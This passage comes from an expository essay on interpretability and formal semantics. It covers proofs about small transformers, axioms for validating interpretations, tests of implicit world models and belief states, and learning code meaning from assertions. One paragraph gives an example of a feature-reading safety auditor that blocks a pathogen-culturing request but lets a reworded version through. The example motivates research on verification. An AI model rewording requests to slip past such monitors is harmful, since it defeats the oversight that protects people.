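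| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| How the network's parts fit together | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3% relies on a theorem about transformers of this shape. For example, the network must be right on the sequence 10, 50, 30, 20 if it is right on every sequence that keeps the 50 as its largest number and the 20 as its last, and uses at most one of the other numbers, such as 10, 50, 10, 20 or 30, 50, 30, 20. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, which, with some further savings, cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

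Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs further by simplifying the network in line with the explanation and assuming the worst case for whatever the explanation left out. They tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network, and among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better.

The main obstacle was noise. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simple one. But if we simplify each matrix separately and assume the small errors combine in the worst possible way, the estimated total error is orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

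Later work tried harder tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* replaced the step that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed by brute force with an explanation, that the neurons approximate an integral, and used it to bound the network's error. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed two conflicting explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues proposed another that incorporates both, and tested it as follows:

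1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find the margin by which the right answer beats the others in the idealized network.
3. Work out the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that difference. The real network must get these right.

A false explanation cannot inflate the result, because it produces an idealized network far from the real one. For 45 of 100 networks, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time brute force took. For most of the rest it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected those networks and found that many did not fit the explanation. One of the two earlier explanations, based on sets of rearrangements called cosets, gave a bound of 0% every time.

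Wu and colleagues point out that this 0% is weak evidence against the coset explanation, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a proof may do so too pessimistically. They treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation. But Méloux and colleagues found many algorithms in one tiny network, so a tight bound probably doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that would work.

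### Four conditions on an interpretation

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) use α and γ differently, to state axioms that an interpretation of a network must meet to count as valid. These axioms are not an axiomatic semantics in Hoare's sense, and satisfying them does not establish that any particular triple {A} N {B} holds of the network.

Let t be the network, cut into components t₁ to tₙ that run one after another, and let h be the proposed algorithm, cut into matching steps h₁ to hₙ. Write t[1..i] for the first i components run in order, and h[1..i] for the first i steps. The map αᵢ reads the algorithm's symbols from the activations after component i, and γᵢ turns symbols back into activations. For inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution, and for every i, the axioms are:

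| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Pr[αᵢ(t[1..i](x)) = h[1..i](α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε |
| Component equivalence | Pr[αᵢ(t[1..i](x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t[1..i−1](x)))] ≥ 1 − ε |
| Prefix replaceability | Pr[t(x) = t[i+1..n](γᵢ(h[1..i](α₀(x))))] ≥ 1 − ε |
| Component replaceability | Pr[t(x) = t[i+1..n](γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t[1..i−1](x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε |

The equivalence axioms compare internal states. Prefix equivalence runs the algorithm from the start and checks that it reaches the same state as the network. Component equivalence restarts the algorithm at each step from the network's own state. The replaceability axioms feed the algorithm's result back into the network and check that the final answer stays the same. Interchange intervention accuracy checks only the final answer.

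In a verifier, γ returns every exact value that an abstract value could stand for, so the verifier misses nothing. In Palumbo and colleagues' examples, γ returns a single typical activation vector. They also let the algorithm be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs and estimate ε by testing.

### A transformer that checks logical formulas

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a formula made of clauses, such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂). The formula is satisfiable if its variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. The researchers trained the transformer on 1.2 million random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

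Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and the network appears to check all of them. Its first block parses the formula by collecting the two halves of each clause in one place. The second block evaluates the formula. Of the 512 neurons in its MLP layer, 34 matter for the answer, and each responds mainly to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. The output layer then acts roughly as an OR, giving "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

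Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments. For example, neuron 36 is active if the formula holds when only x₀ and x₁ are true. The other description uses small decision trees, which can add exceptions. For neuron 36, the exception is that the formula must not also hold when only x₁ and x₃ are true. The error rates ε below are for the decision trees, and each is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

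| Axiom | Parser | Neurons | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The parser matched the network's state on every test formula, but only because Palumbo and colleagues counted "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If order matters, the error is 84.9%. Ignoring order is reasonable here because order makes little difference to the second block. They faced a similar choice with a modular-addition network. One of its intermediate states always matched the proposed algorithm when states with the same later effects counted as equal, but never matched when the numbers had to agree to one decimal place.

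The decision trees were wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons on 18.2% of formulas. The simpler lists made such errors on 30.9%, but they predicted the network's final answer better, with an error of 0.3% against 1.3% for the trees. An analyst who checked only outputs would therefore have chosen the lists, even though they describe the network's internal states less accurately.

The OR is also less exact than it looks in the table. The map α counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but γ sets active neurons to 2. When Palumbo and colleagues removed this boost, replacing the neurons with the decision trees changed almost a quarter of the network's answers. In the real network, several moderately active neurons may have to add up before the answer becomes "satisfiable", whereas an OR needs only one active input.

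### Why checking the parts is not enough

Component equivalence starts each step from the network's own state, so it never tests what a step does with an earlier step's mistake. Suppose every step of the algorithm is wrong on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs. The first i + 1 steps give the right state whenever the first i steps do and step i + 1 is also right, so in the worst case the errors add up:

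Pr[the first i steps give the wrong state] ≤ i · ε₀

With an error of 1% per step, the bound reaches 100% after a hundred steps and is uninformative. Even if the errors were independent, all hundred steps would be right only about 37% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a bound for replaceability only by assuming that every component is reversible and that γ exactly undoes α.

They also damaged their own interpretation to see which axioms would detect the damage. They replaced each clause the parser produced with a random one 1% of the time, so about one formula in ten contained an error. The component scores for the later steps did not change, but the prefix equivalence error after the OR rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. That is still far below the error after the parser, because many mistakes in the OR's inputs don't change its output. The component scores therefore understated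 the overall error and the worst-case sum overstated it, so the steps have to be tested together.

Hoare triples can be chained without losing certainty. From {A} P {B} and {B} Q {C}, we can infer that C holds if we start from A and run P and then Q, and we can extend the chain as far as we like. This works because B holds for every state that P can produce from A, not just for most of them. The difficulty is finding a B that we can prove holds after P and that is strong enough to guarantee C after Q.

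### Choosing what to prove

One objection to the axiomatic reading is that someone has to choose the properties in advance. A guarantee about small changes to pixels doesn't cover a rotated 7, and it is hard to see how to write "never deceives the user" as a postcondition that a verifier could check.

A network can also satisfy a property for the wrong reason. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers read in place of a model's own activations. We might want to prove that the most active features stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. But a replacement network that always showed the same harmless features would satisfy this property whatever the model was doing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also try to prove that the replacement stays close to the model. Adding a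 property is the right sort of reply to the objection, since we can add more as we discover what we left out, and the list at least makes our choices explicit. The other readings of meaning also depend on choices about the size of a step or which effects the observer can see.

Palumbo and colleagues' error rates apply to random formulas like the ones they tested, and could be much higher on formulas designed to mislead the interpretation. A triple covers every input that meets its precondition, including inputs designed to mislead. The accuracy bounds in compact proofs also take every input into account, but they are weaker than a triple because they don't limit which inputs the network fails on. In the task of finding the largest of four numbers, for example, a network could fail whenever all four were below 30 and still be right on 95% of sequences.

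### Proofs for larger models

Proofs get harder as networks grow, and researchers have proved little about whole language models so far. Ladner and Althoff give an example of why such proofs would be useful. A safety auditor reads the features for a request about culturing a pathogen and blocks it. When the same request is reworded, its most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

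To look for guarantees against this, they formed a set containing the effects of swapping words in sentences for synonyms, then used a verifier to calculate an upper bound on how far each replacement network could depart from the model at each layer. In GPT-2, the bound was larger in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger gaps there, so the increase isn't explained by the verifier overestimating the gap. Retraining one of the sparse autoencoders with the verifier's bounds as part of the objective cut the guaranteed maximum gap by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would survive the synonym swaps. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time.

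For whole models, Ladner and Althoff propose chaining guarantees much as Hoare's rule does. They would prove a property of each block separately, then check that every output one block can produce is in the set of inputs assumed for the next. So far the assumed sets are too small, by a factor of about five at the layer they retrained.

Compact proofs have run into similar trouble. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model and task. It derives the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The error bound grows from layer to layer:

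new bound = K · old bound + error added at this layer

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 at every layer, an error in the first layer could grow about a million times over the next 20. The resulting guarantees are worthless for a whole model, though not for a single MLP layer. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of the worst case. That could scale better, but it would give up the certainty that distinguishes a proof from a test.

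### From all the properties back to the function

A single triple says little about a network, but all of its triples together fix its denotation. Suppose networks N and M compute different functions. Then for some input v they give different outputs, and the triple

{the input is v} N {the output is N(v)}

becomes false if we put M in place of N. So two networks that satisfy exactly the same triples must compute the same function. Conversely, as with the doubling programs, the function determines which triples hold. Hornischer describes this correspondence between properties and denotations as Stone duality and credits it to a 1991 paper by Samson Abramsky. In Hornischer's semantics for training, a triple {φ} T {ψ} means that whenever we observe the property φ, we will observe ψ after the next training step.

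A clock network and a pizza network that both add correctly therefore satisfy exactly the same triples about their answers. To tell them apart, we need assertions about the middle of a run, like the ones Floyd attached to the arrows of a flowchart. "After the two numbers combine, the resulting point lies on the circle" is true of the clock but generally false of the pizza, whose midpoint falls inside it. With enough such assertions, we can describe a network's steps as well as its function. So the three readings differ in how much of a network they describe, and all three can be true of it at once.

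## Do a model's internal states match what can happen next?

After a language model has read some text, its activations are its state, much as the values of x and y are a program's state halfway through a run. We can apply full abstraction to these states by treating the text read so far (the history) as the fragment and whatever follows it as the context. Two histories are equivalent if no continuation distinguishes them, and a model's states are fully abstract if two histories lead to the same state exactly when they are equivalent.

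### Histories with the same future

Consider a log of what happens to a door that starts closed. The entry `open` may appear only when the door is closed, `close` only when it is open, and `knock` at any time. The histories `knock, open` and `open, close, open` look different, but both leave the door open, so exactly the same entries can follow. In general, let L be the set of legal sequences, and write hx for the history h followed by the continuation x. Then

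h ~ h′ exactly when, for every x, hx is in L exactly when h′x is in L

The legal histories of the door fall into just two classes, although there are infinitely many of them.

These classes can serve as the states of a machine. If h ~ h′, then ha ~ h′a for any token a, because if a continuation z separated ha from h′a, then az would separate h from h′. The next class therefore depends only on the present class and the next token. No correct machine can have fewer states, since a machine that reaches the same state after two histories must treat all their continuations alike. The number of classes is finite exactly when a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, can recognise L. This result is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s.

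This equivalence depends only on which continuations are possible. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, also takes account of how likely they are:

h ~ h′ exactly when Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′) for every possible future

This is predictive equivalence, and its classes are called causal states. It can separate histories that the first definition merges, because two histories may allow the same continuations but with different probabilities.

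When an agent acts on its surroundings, we also have to say which futures we mean. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) describe an environment with a hidden bit. One action keeps the bit as it is, another resets it at random, and every observation is a noisy reading of it. If the agent may keep the bit indefinitely, evidence about it can keep accumulating and there are infinitely many causal states, but if the agent always resets the bit after one or two steps, there are finitely many. Restricting the agent's actions merges histories that would otherwise count as different, just as excluding call/cc from contexts merged programs.

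### The model's outputs and the world's futures

We can compare a model's states with the model's own future outputs or with what can really happen next. These comparisons come out differently.

| Futures compared | Does the same state mean the same future? | Does the same future mean the same state? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own outputs | Always, for complete states | Not necessarily |
| What can really happen | Not necessarily: the model may merge too much | Not necessarily: the model may split too much |

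A model's complete state is everything the rest of its computation can use. In a transformer, this includes the activations at all earlier positions, because attention can still read them. If two histories leave the same complete state, all later outputs have the same probabilities, since the same weights are applied to the same numbers. Histories that leave different complete states can also lead to the same probabilities, because a model may keep a detail that never affects its output.

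A model's internal states can fail to match the real door in two ways. A model that keeps only the last entry is in the same state after `knock` as after `open, knock`, though the door is closed after the first and open after the second. A model can also have different states for histories with the same future, for example if it counts the knocks.

Ordinary training does not force a model to merge equivalent histories. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it has no particular reason to compress the past into a summary.

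Exact equality is also too strict for real activations. A state consists of thousands of numbers, and two different histories almost never produce exactly the same numbers, so nearly every history would be in its own class. We therefore need to count states as the same when they differ by no more than some tolerance ε. But this doesn't divide states into separate classes, because two states can both match a third without matching each other. If ε is 1, for example, 0 matches 0.8 and 0.8 matches 1.6, but 0 doesn't match 1.6.

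Choosing a tolerance for differences between activations is also hard, because later layers may ignore a large difference and amplify a small one. It makes more sense to compare the futures that an observer could distinguish. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) does this for observers with limited abilities. In one small grid world, replacing four possible observations, such as "north-west", with "north" and "south" cut the largest distance between states from 0.343 to 0.167, so more states fall within a given tolerance. In another test problem, the number of states fell from 257 to between three and five.

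We can't tell from a probe whether a model merges equivalent histories. A probe for whether the door is open maps many different activations to the answer "open", regardless of how else they differ. If the probe is always right, the model's activations distinguish open doors from closed ones. But the model might still behave differently after two histories that both leave the door open.

### Almost always right about the next move

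*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the Myhill–Nerode equivalence into a test. Earlier researchers had checked whether a model's next token was legal. The paper proves that a model that identifies exactly the legal next tokens after every history is also right about all longer continuations, since a continuation is a sequence of next tokens. But a model that is nearly right about next tokens can still be very far from tracking the state.

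Their example is a version of Connect-4 with no winner, in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

This test can miss the difference between an empty board and one with a single disk in column 1. Any sequence of up to 999 moves is legal on both boards or on neither. The shortest sequence that separates them puts 1,000 disks in column 1, which only the empty board has room for. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the interior. The boundary consists of those that are legal from only one state and end at the first move that separates the two. For one pair of half-filled boards, the shortest boundary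 sequence has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate the boards.

They measure two things:

- **Compression** starts with two histories that lead to the same state. The model generates continuations after one history, and the test checks whether it would also accept them after the other. A low score means that the model splits too much.
- **Distinction** starts with two histories that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is really legal after the first and illegal after the second. Low recall means that the model merges too much.

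The random player treats all histories alike, so it would score perfectly on compression, but its distinction recall is 0. Trained models give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens has a probability above 0.01. For compression, they try 30 continuations per pair, and the pair fails if the model rejects even one. The compression scores are upper limits because more continuations could only reveal more failures.

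### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The state is the current intersection and the destination, about 21 million combinations in all. They trained transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes through simulated traffic, and on random walks.

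| Training data | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Routes with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures in the second column are rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time, but it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike in 90% of tests. The random-walk model almost never confused different states, but it failed to treat routes to the same state alike in half the tests. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, it scored 100% on this compression test.

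The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real ones. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

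In practice, detours often led the models to produce invalid routes. The researchers randomly replaced some of each model's chosen turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model did far better, still producing valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

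Two models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games, showed an even sharper contrast. Both did well on the older next-move and probe tests.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

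Part of the difference in compression may come from the gap between legal and likely moves. In championship play, the order of earlier moves may reveal something about the players and therefore about their next moves. An ideal predictor of those games would then distinguish some move sequences that lead to the same board. But this can't explain why the championship model started making illegal moves after a detour.

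Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored 0.21 on compression because it often treated the same additional clue differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seatings. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### What was inside the taxi model

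Vafa and colleagues concluded that the random-walk model was very far from recovering the real street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside the model. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations at least 90% of the time. A probe also correctly identified the next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves tested at new intersections.

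The model used this information. Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations so that they represented the taxi at another intersection, one step from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the right move from the new position in more than half the trials.

They traced most of the illegal moves to interference. The model represents over 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current position is weak, another intersection's direction can become the strongest, and the model makes a move that is legal there instead. Often that move is also legal at the current position, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The errors mostly came after long rides that were still far from their destination, a situation the training data almost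 never contained.

The reconstructed map therefore showed what the model did under difficult conditions, and was a poor guide to the map it had stored. But the compression failures remain. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection with the same destination. Both routes in every pair decoded to the correct intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the compression test.

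They attribute these failures to difficult continuations, during which the model loses track of its position. When they moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, while the probe still decoded the state correctly after both routes in 99.8% of cases. I think they're right about where the visible errors arise, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation. If two routes had left the same complete state, the model would have given every continuation the same probability after both, however difficult it was. So the routes must have left some other difference in the activations, which the probe ignored and which later affected the outputs.

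Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout each ride raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, so representing position more reliably helps. Teoh and colleagues changed the training instead, making six passes through the random-walk data rather than one. An ordinary transformer trained this way scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes on 85% of tests with random detours. A second transformer, trained to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token, reached 0.71 and 95%.

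In theory, perfect training of this kind makes the hidden state b a belief state, which means that it holds everything the history reveals about the future:

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | history], for every bounded function f

where E is the expected value. This rules out merging too much. It doesn't rule out splitting too much, because a complete copy of the history also satisfies the equation.

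Improving one score can lower the other. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a model on the shortest-route data to predict several tokens ahead improved compression but slightly reduced distinction precision. An additional training method restored the balance.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences that would lead models trained on a board game to make illegal moves, and found some for every training method it tried. Probes for the board position seemed mostly independent of the moves the models generated, unlike the position signal in the taxi model.

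Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, measured compression and distinction on neurons instead of outputs. Their small transformer combined a series of operations with 60 possible resulting states, writing down the state after each operation. Both scores were close to 100%. Late in the network, mostly the same neurons activated for a given state, whichever operation and previous state had produced it. But this task makes merging much easier, because each written state contains all the information about the past needed for the next step.

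### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board, but often a history is only evidence about the state of the world. The simplest standard example is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token each time. A reader who sees only the tokens can at best hold a belief, which assigns a probability to each state.

Let η be the belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the chances of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. After seeing x, the new belief is

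η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 with equal probability, and repeats. Its states are Z, O and R, for "about to emit zero", "one" and "random". Before we see any output, each state has a probability of 1/3. The probability that the process starts in Z, emits a 0 and moves to O is 1/3. The probability that it starts in R, emits a 0 and moves to Z is 1/6. If we see a 0, we divide each by their total of 1/2, which gives 2/3 for O and 1/3 for Z. If a 1 comes next, only O could have emitted it, so the process must now be in R.

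| Digits seen | Z | O | R | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three histories give the same prediction for the next digit, but they have different futures. Two histories that lead to the same belief always have the same future.

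Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on another process with three hidden states. The correct beliefs for this process form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from the 64 dimensions of the final activations to the plane of the triangle reproduced the fractal closely. When they fitted the map to only 20% of the data, it still worked on the other 80%. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so the map was not creating the shape by itself.

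A second process had 36 possible beliefs, many with the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs closely matched distances in the transformer's representation (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions matched them much less well (R² = 0.31). So the transformer kept information about the future beyond the next token. Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they combined the activations from all layers. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, later found that intermediate layers form fractals closely related, but not identical, to those of the ideal beliefs.

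### Testing more than decoding

These maps are probes, so they show that a transformer's activations contain the beliefs, but not whether training put them there or whether the model uses them. Abdullah X (2026) tested both in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, using 15 small transformers trained on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. The processes had an easy version, in which each token gave a lot of information about the hidden state, and a hard version, in which it gave very little. All the models predicted almost as well as possible.

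A probe recovered the correct beliefs from the trained models with R² between 0.78 and 0.93. But it did about as well on untrained networks with random weights, and a probe given just the last four tokens did as well or better. When a few recent tokens largely determine the belief, any network that passes them along will do well on this test. For such processes, a successful probe is not evidence that the model has learned to track beliefs.

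X then grouped the activations into four clusters and swapped activations between histories. If a cluster corresponds to a real state, swapping activations within it should hardly change the output. The table shows the average change, measured as KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Version | Swap within a cluster | Swap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 |
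| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 |

This comes much closer to testing whether the model merges histories. The clusters worked well in the easy version, where a swap between clusters had 27 times as much effect as a swap within one, but in the hard version the ratio was only three. X also replaced activations with a cluster's average, and in the hard version choosing the right cluster made almost no difference. That counts against describing the model with four separate states, but not against the idea that it tracks beliefs, which vary continuously when the evidence is weak.

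The number of dimensions a model uses gives another kind of evidence. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens. A model that kept one belief about all five together would need 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 10. Accounting for 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after, although the model had 120 available. The trained model's activations therefore had little room for irrelevant details of the history, though some could remain in the last 5%.

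They also replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. Representing these beliefs separately then loses information, so some histories with different futures get the same representation. Models still began with about 10 dimensions at every noise level. They used more later in training when the noise was high, but stayed close to 10 when there was only a little noise. Early in training, these models therefore tend to merge histories that have different futures.

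*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to processes that take each other's output as input. The ideal belief still separates into one part for each process, and linear probes recovered both parts almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that held the belief about one process with the belief from a different history. This moved the model's prediction about 98% of the way to what it should be for the new combination, so the model was using these beliefs. Steering worked less well for some other processes.

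They also varied the number of processes from two to five. With five, separate beliefs need at most 40 dimensions, while a joint belief could need up to 59,048. With three or more processes, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in the transformers' internal states was within one of the number predicted for separate beliefs.

In another experiment, hiding the outputs of one of two processes raised the number of dimensions an ideal predictor needs from 8 to about 22, because its beliefs about the two processes no longer separate. The transformers also used more dimensions. An observer who sees less may therefore need a more complicated state, even though it has fewer observations to predict.

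### How far this carries over to language models

The belief experiments all used small transformers and artificial processes, for which the researchers could calculate the right answer. X makes no claim about frontier models, and Ehrlich and colleagues say the crucial next step is to find beliefs in a network without knowing them beforehand. Shai and colleagues are more optimistic about the separate beliefs they found in 2026. They argue that large models face extreme pressure to represent the world in parts, because a joint representation would need far more dimensions than any model has. This is a good reason to look for separate beliefs in large models, but no one can yet write down the process that generates human text, so it is hard to check whether a language model's beliefs are correct.

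Another difficulty is that hardly any two texts are equivalent if every continuation is allowed. Suppose one conversation begins "The door is open" and another "The door isn't closed". Almost any continuation about the door would fit both equally well, but a user might also ask "What was my fourth word?" A model has to distinguish the two texts to answer correctly, so doing so doesn't mean it has misunderstood either sentence.

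We therefore have to choose which continuations count. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, define equivalence between inputs relative to a chosen range of contexts and a chosen task. They taught language models a general rule about remainders, then an exception for a group of numbers the models had not yet seen. The models often extended the rule to the new group, but learning the exception then changed answers that should have stayed the same. We would expect this if the models used one internal state for both groups, although Park and Choi did not identify that state.

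Continuations that run the code can't distinguish the doubling programs `y := x + x` and `y := 2 * x`, but a question about which symbols appear in the code can. A model that reads code needs to answer both kinds of question, so its complete states for the two programs should differ. The model represents what the programs do if some part of its state is the same for both programs and guides its answers about running them.

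## Do language models represent what code does or only how it is written?

Code is a good test of whether language models represent meaning, because the semantics of a programming language fixes what each program denotes, and anyone can check an answer by running the program. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* that no model could learn these denotations from text alone. They imagined a learner that reads all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. Nothing in the code specifies how a machine should interpret it, so in their view the learner could never learn what the programs do.

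One reply is that programmers also write unit tests, which check that code gives the expected result. A test such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` stops with an error if the two sides of `==` differ. Programmers mostly write tests they expect to pass, so a learner that reads enough of them could work out which expressions have the same value. Bender and Koller granted that tests could supply meaning, but only to a learner built with the ability to recognise and interpret them.

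### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this dispute into mathematics. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of the expression e in the context κ, the text on either side of it. Their assertion oracle answers one kind of question:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The oracle is an idealised unit test. A learner can query it about any two expressions in any context and always get a correct answer. Assertions in real code supply only some of these answers, so a learner can't do anything with them that it couldn't do with the oracle.

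The learner has two parts. An emulator μ turns each expression into a representation, and may consult the oracle along the way. A comparator δ, which has no access to the oracle, takes two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions are equal there. A class of languages is emulatable if a single μ and a single δ satisfy

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1

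for every language in the class, every context κ, and all expressions e and e′ that are valid in κ. Roughly, μ corresponds to a language model that has learned from assertions, and δ to a probe that reads its activations.

Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is possible for strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Sums of whole numbers are an example. The emulator finds a standard form for each expression:

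1. List all possible strings, shortest first.
2. Ask the oracle whether the expression has the same value as each string in turn.
3. Stop at the first match and return its position in the list.

For `2+2`, `1+3` and `4`, the first match is `4`, so all three get the same number. The search always ends because the expression itself is in the list. The comparator only needs to check whether two numbers are equal, and the result holds in every context because values don't change with context.

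Even here, the learner finds out only which expressions match, and the oracle's answers never connect `4` to four of anything. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system without grounding can't understand an expression's meaning if that meaning is the thing in the world the expression refers to.

Variables make a language non-transparent, since `x` is 3 after `x := 3` and 5 after `x := 5`. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the doubling programs. Some non-transparent languages are emulatable, but Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of them that is not. Each language is a fragment of Python with an extra symbol `M`, which stands for a fixed number m that may be infinite. The learner isn't given m. Every program defines a function `leq()` that returns whether some number n is less than `M`, then prints either `leq()` or `True`.

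Suppose m is infinite. The learner queries the oracle about finitely many values of n, the largest of which is 1,000,000, and the oracle always answers that `leq()` and `True` agree. If m had been 1,000,001, every answer would have been the same, so μ would have produced the same representations and δ the same verdicts. But the correct verdicts differ when n is 1,000,001, so δ must be wrong in one of the two languages. More computing power wouldn't help δ, because the oracle's answers don't distinguish the two languages.

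The counterexample doesn't clearly separate form from meaning, because it applies to any finite set of examples, whether they are assertions or actual runs. Someone who ran these programs would see only whether `leq()` printed `True` for each n they tried, which is exactly what the oracle reveals. The counterexample also depends on n having no upper limit. If n can't exceed a million, about 20 questions are enough to find the cut-off by halving the range each time.

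### A weaker standard than full abstraction

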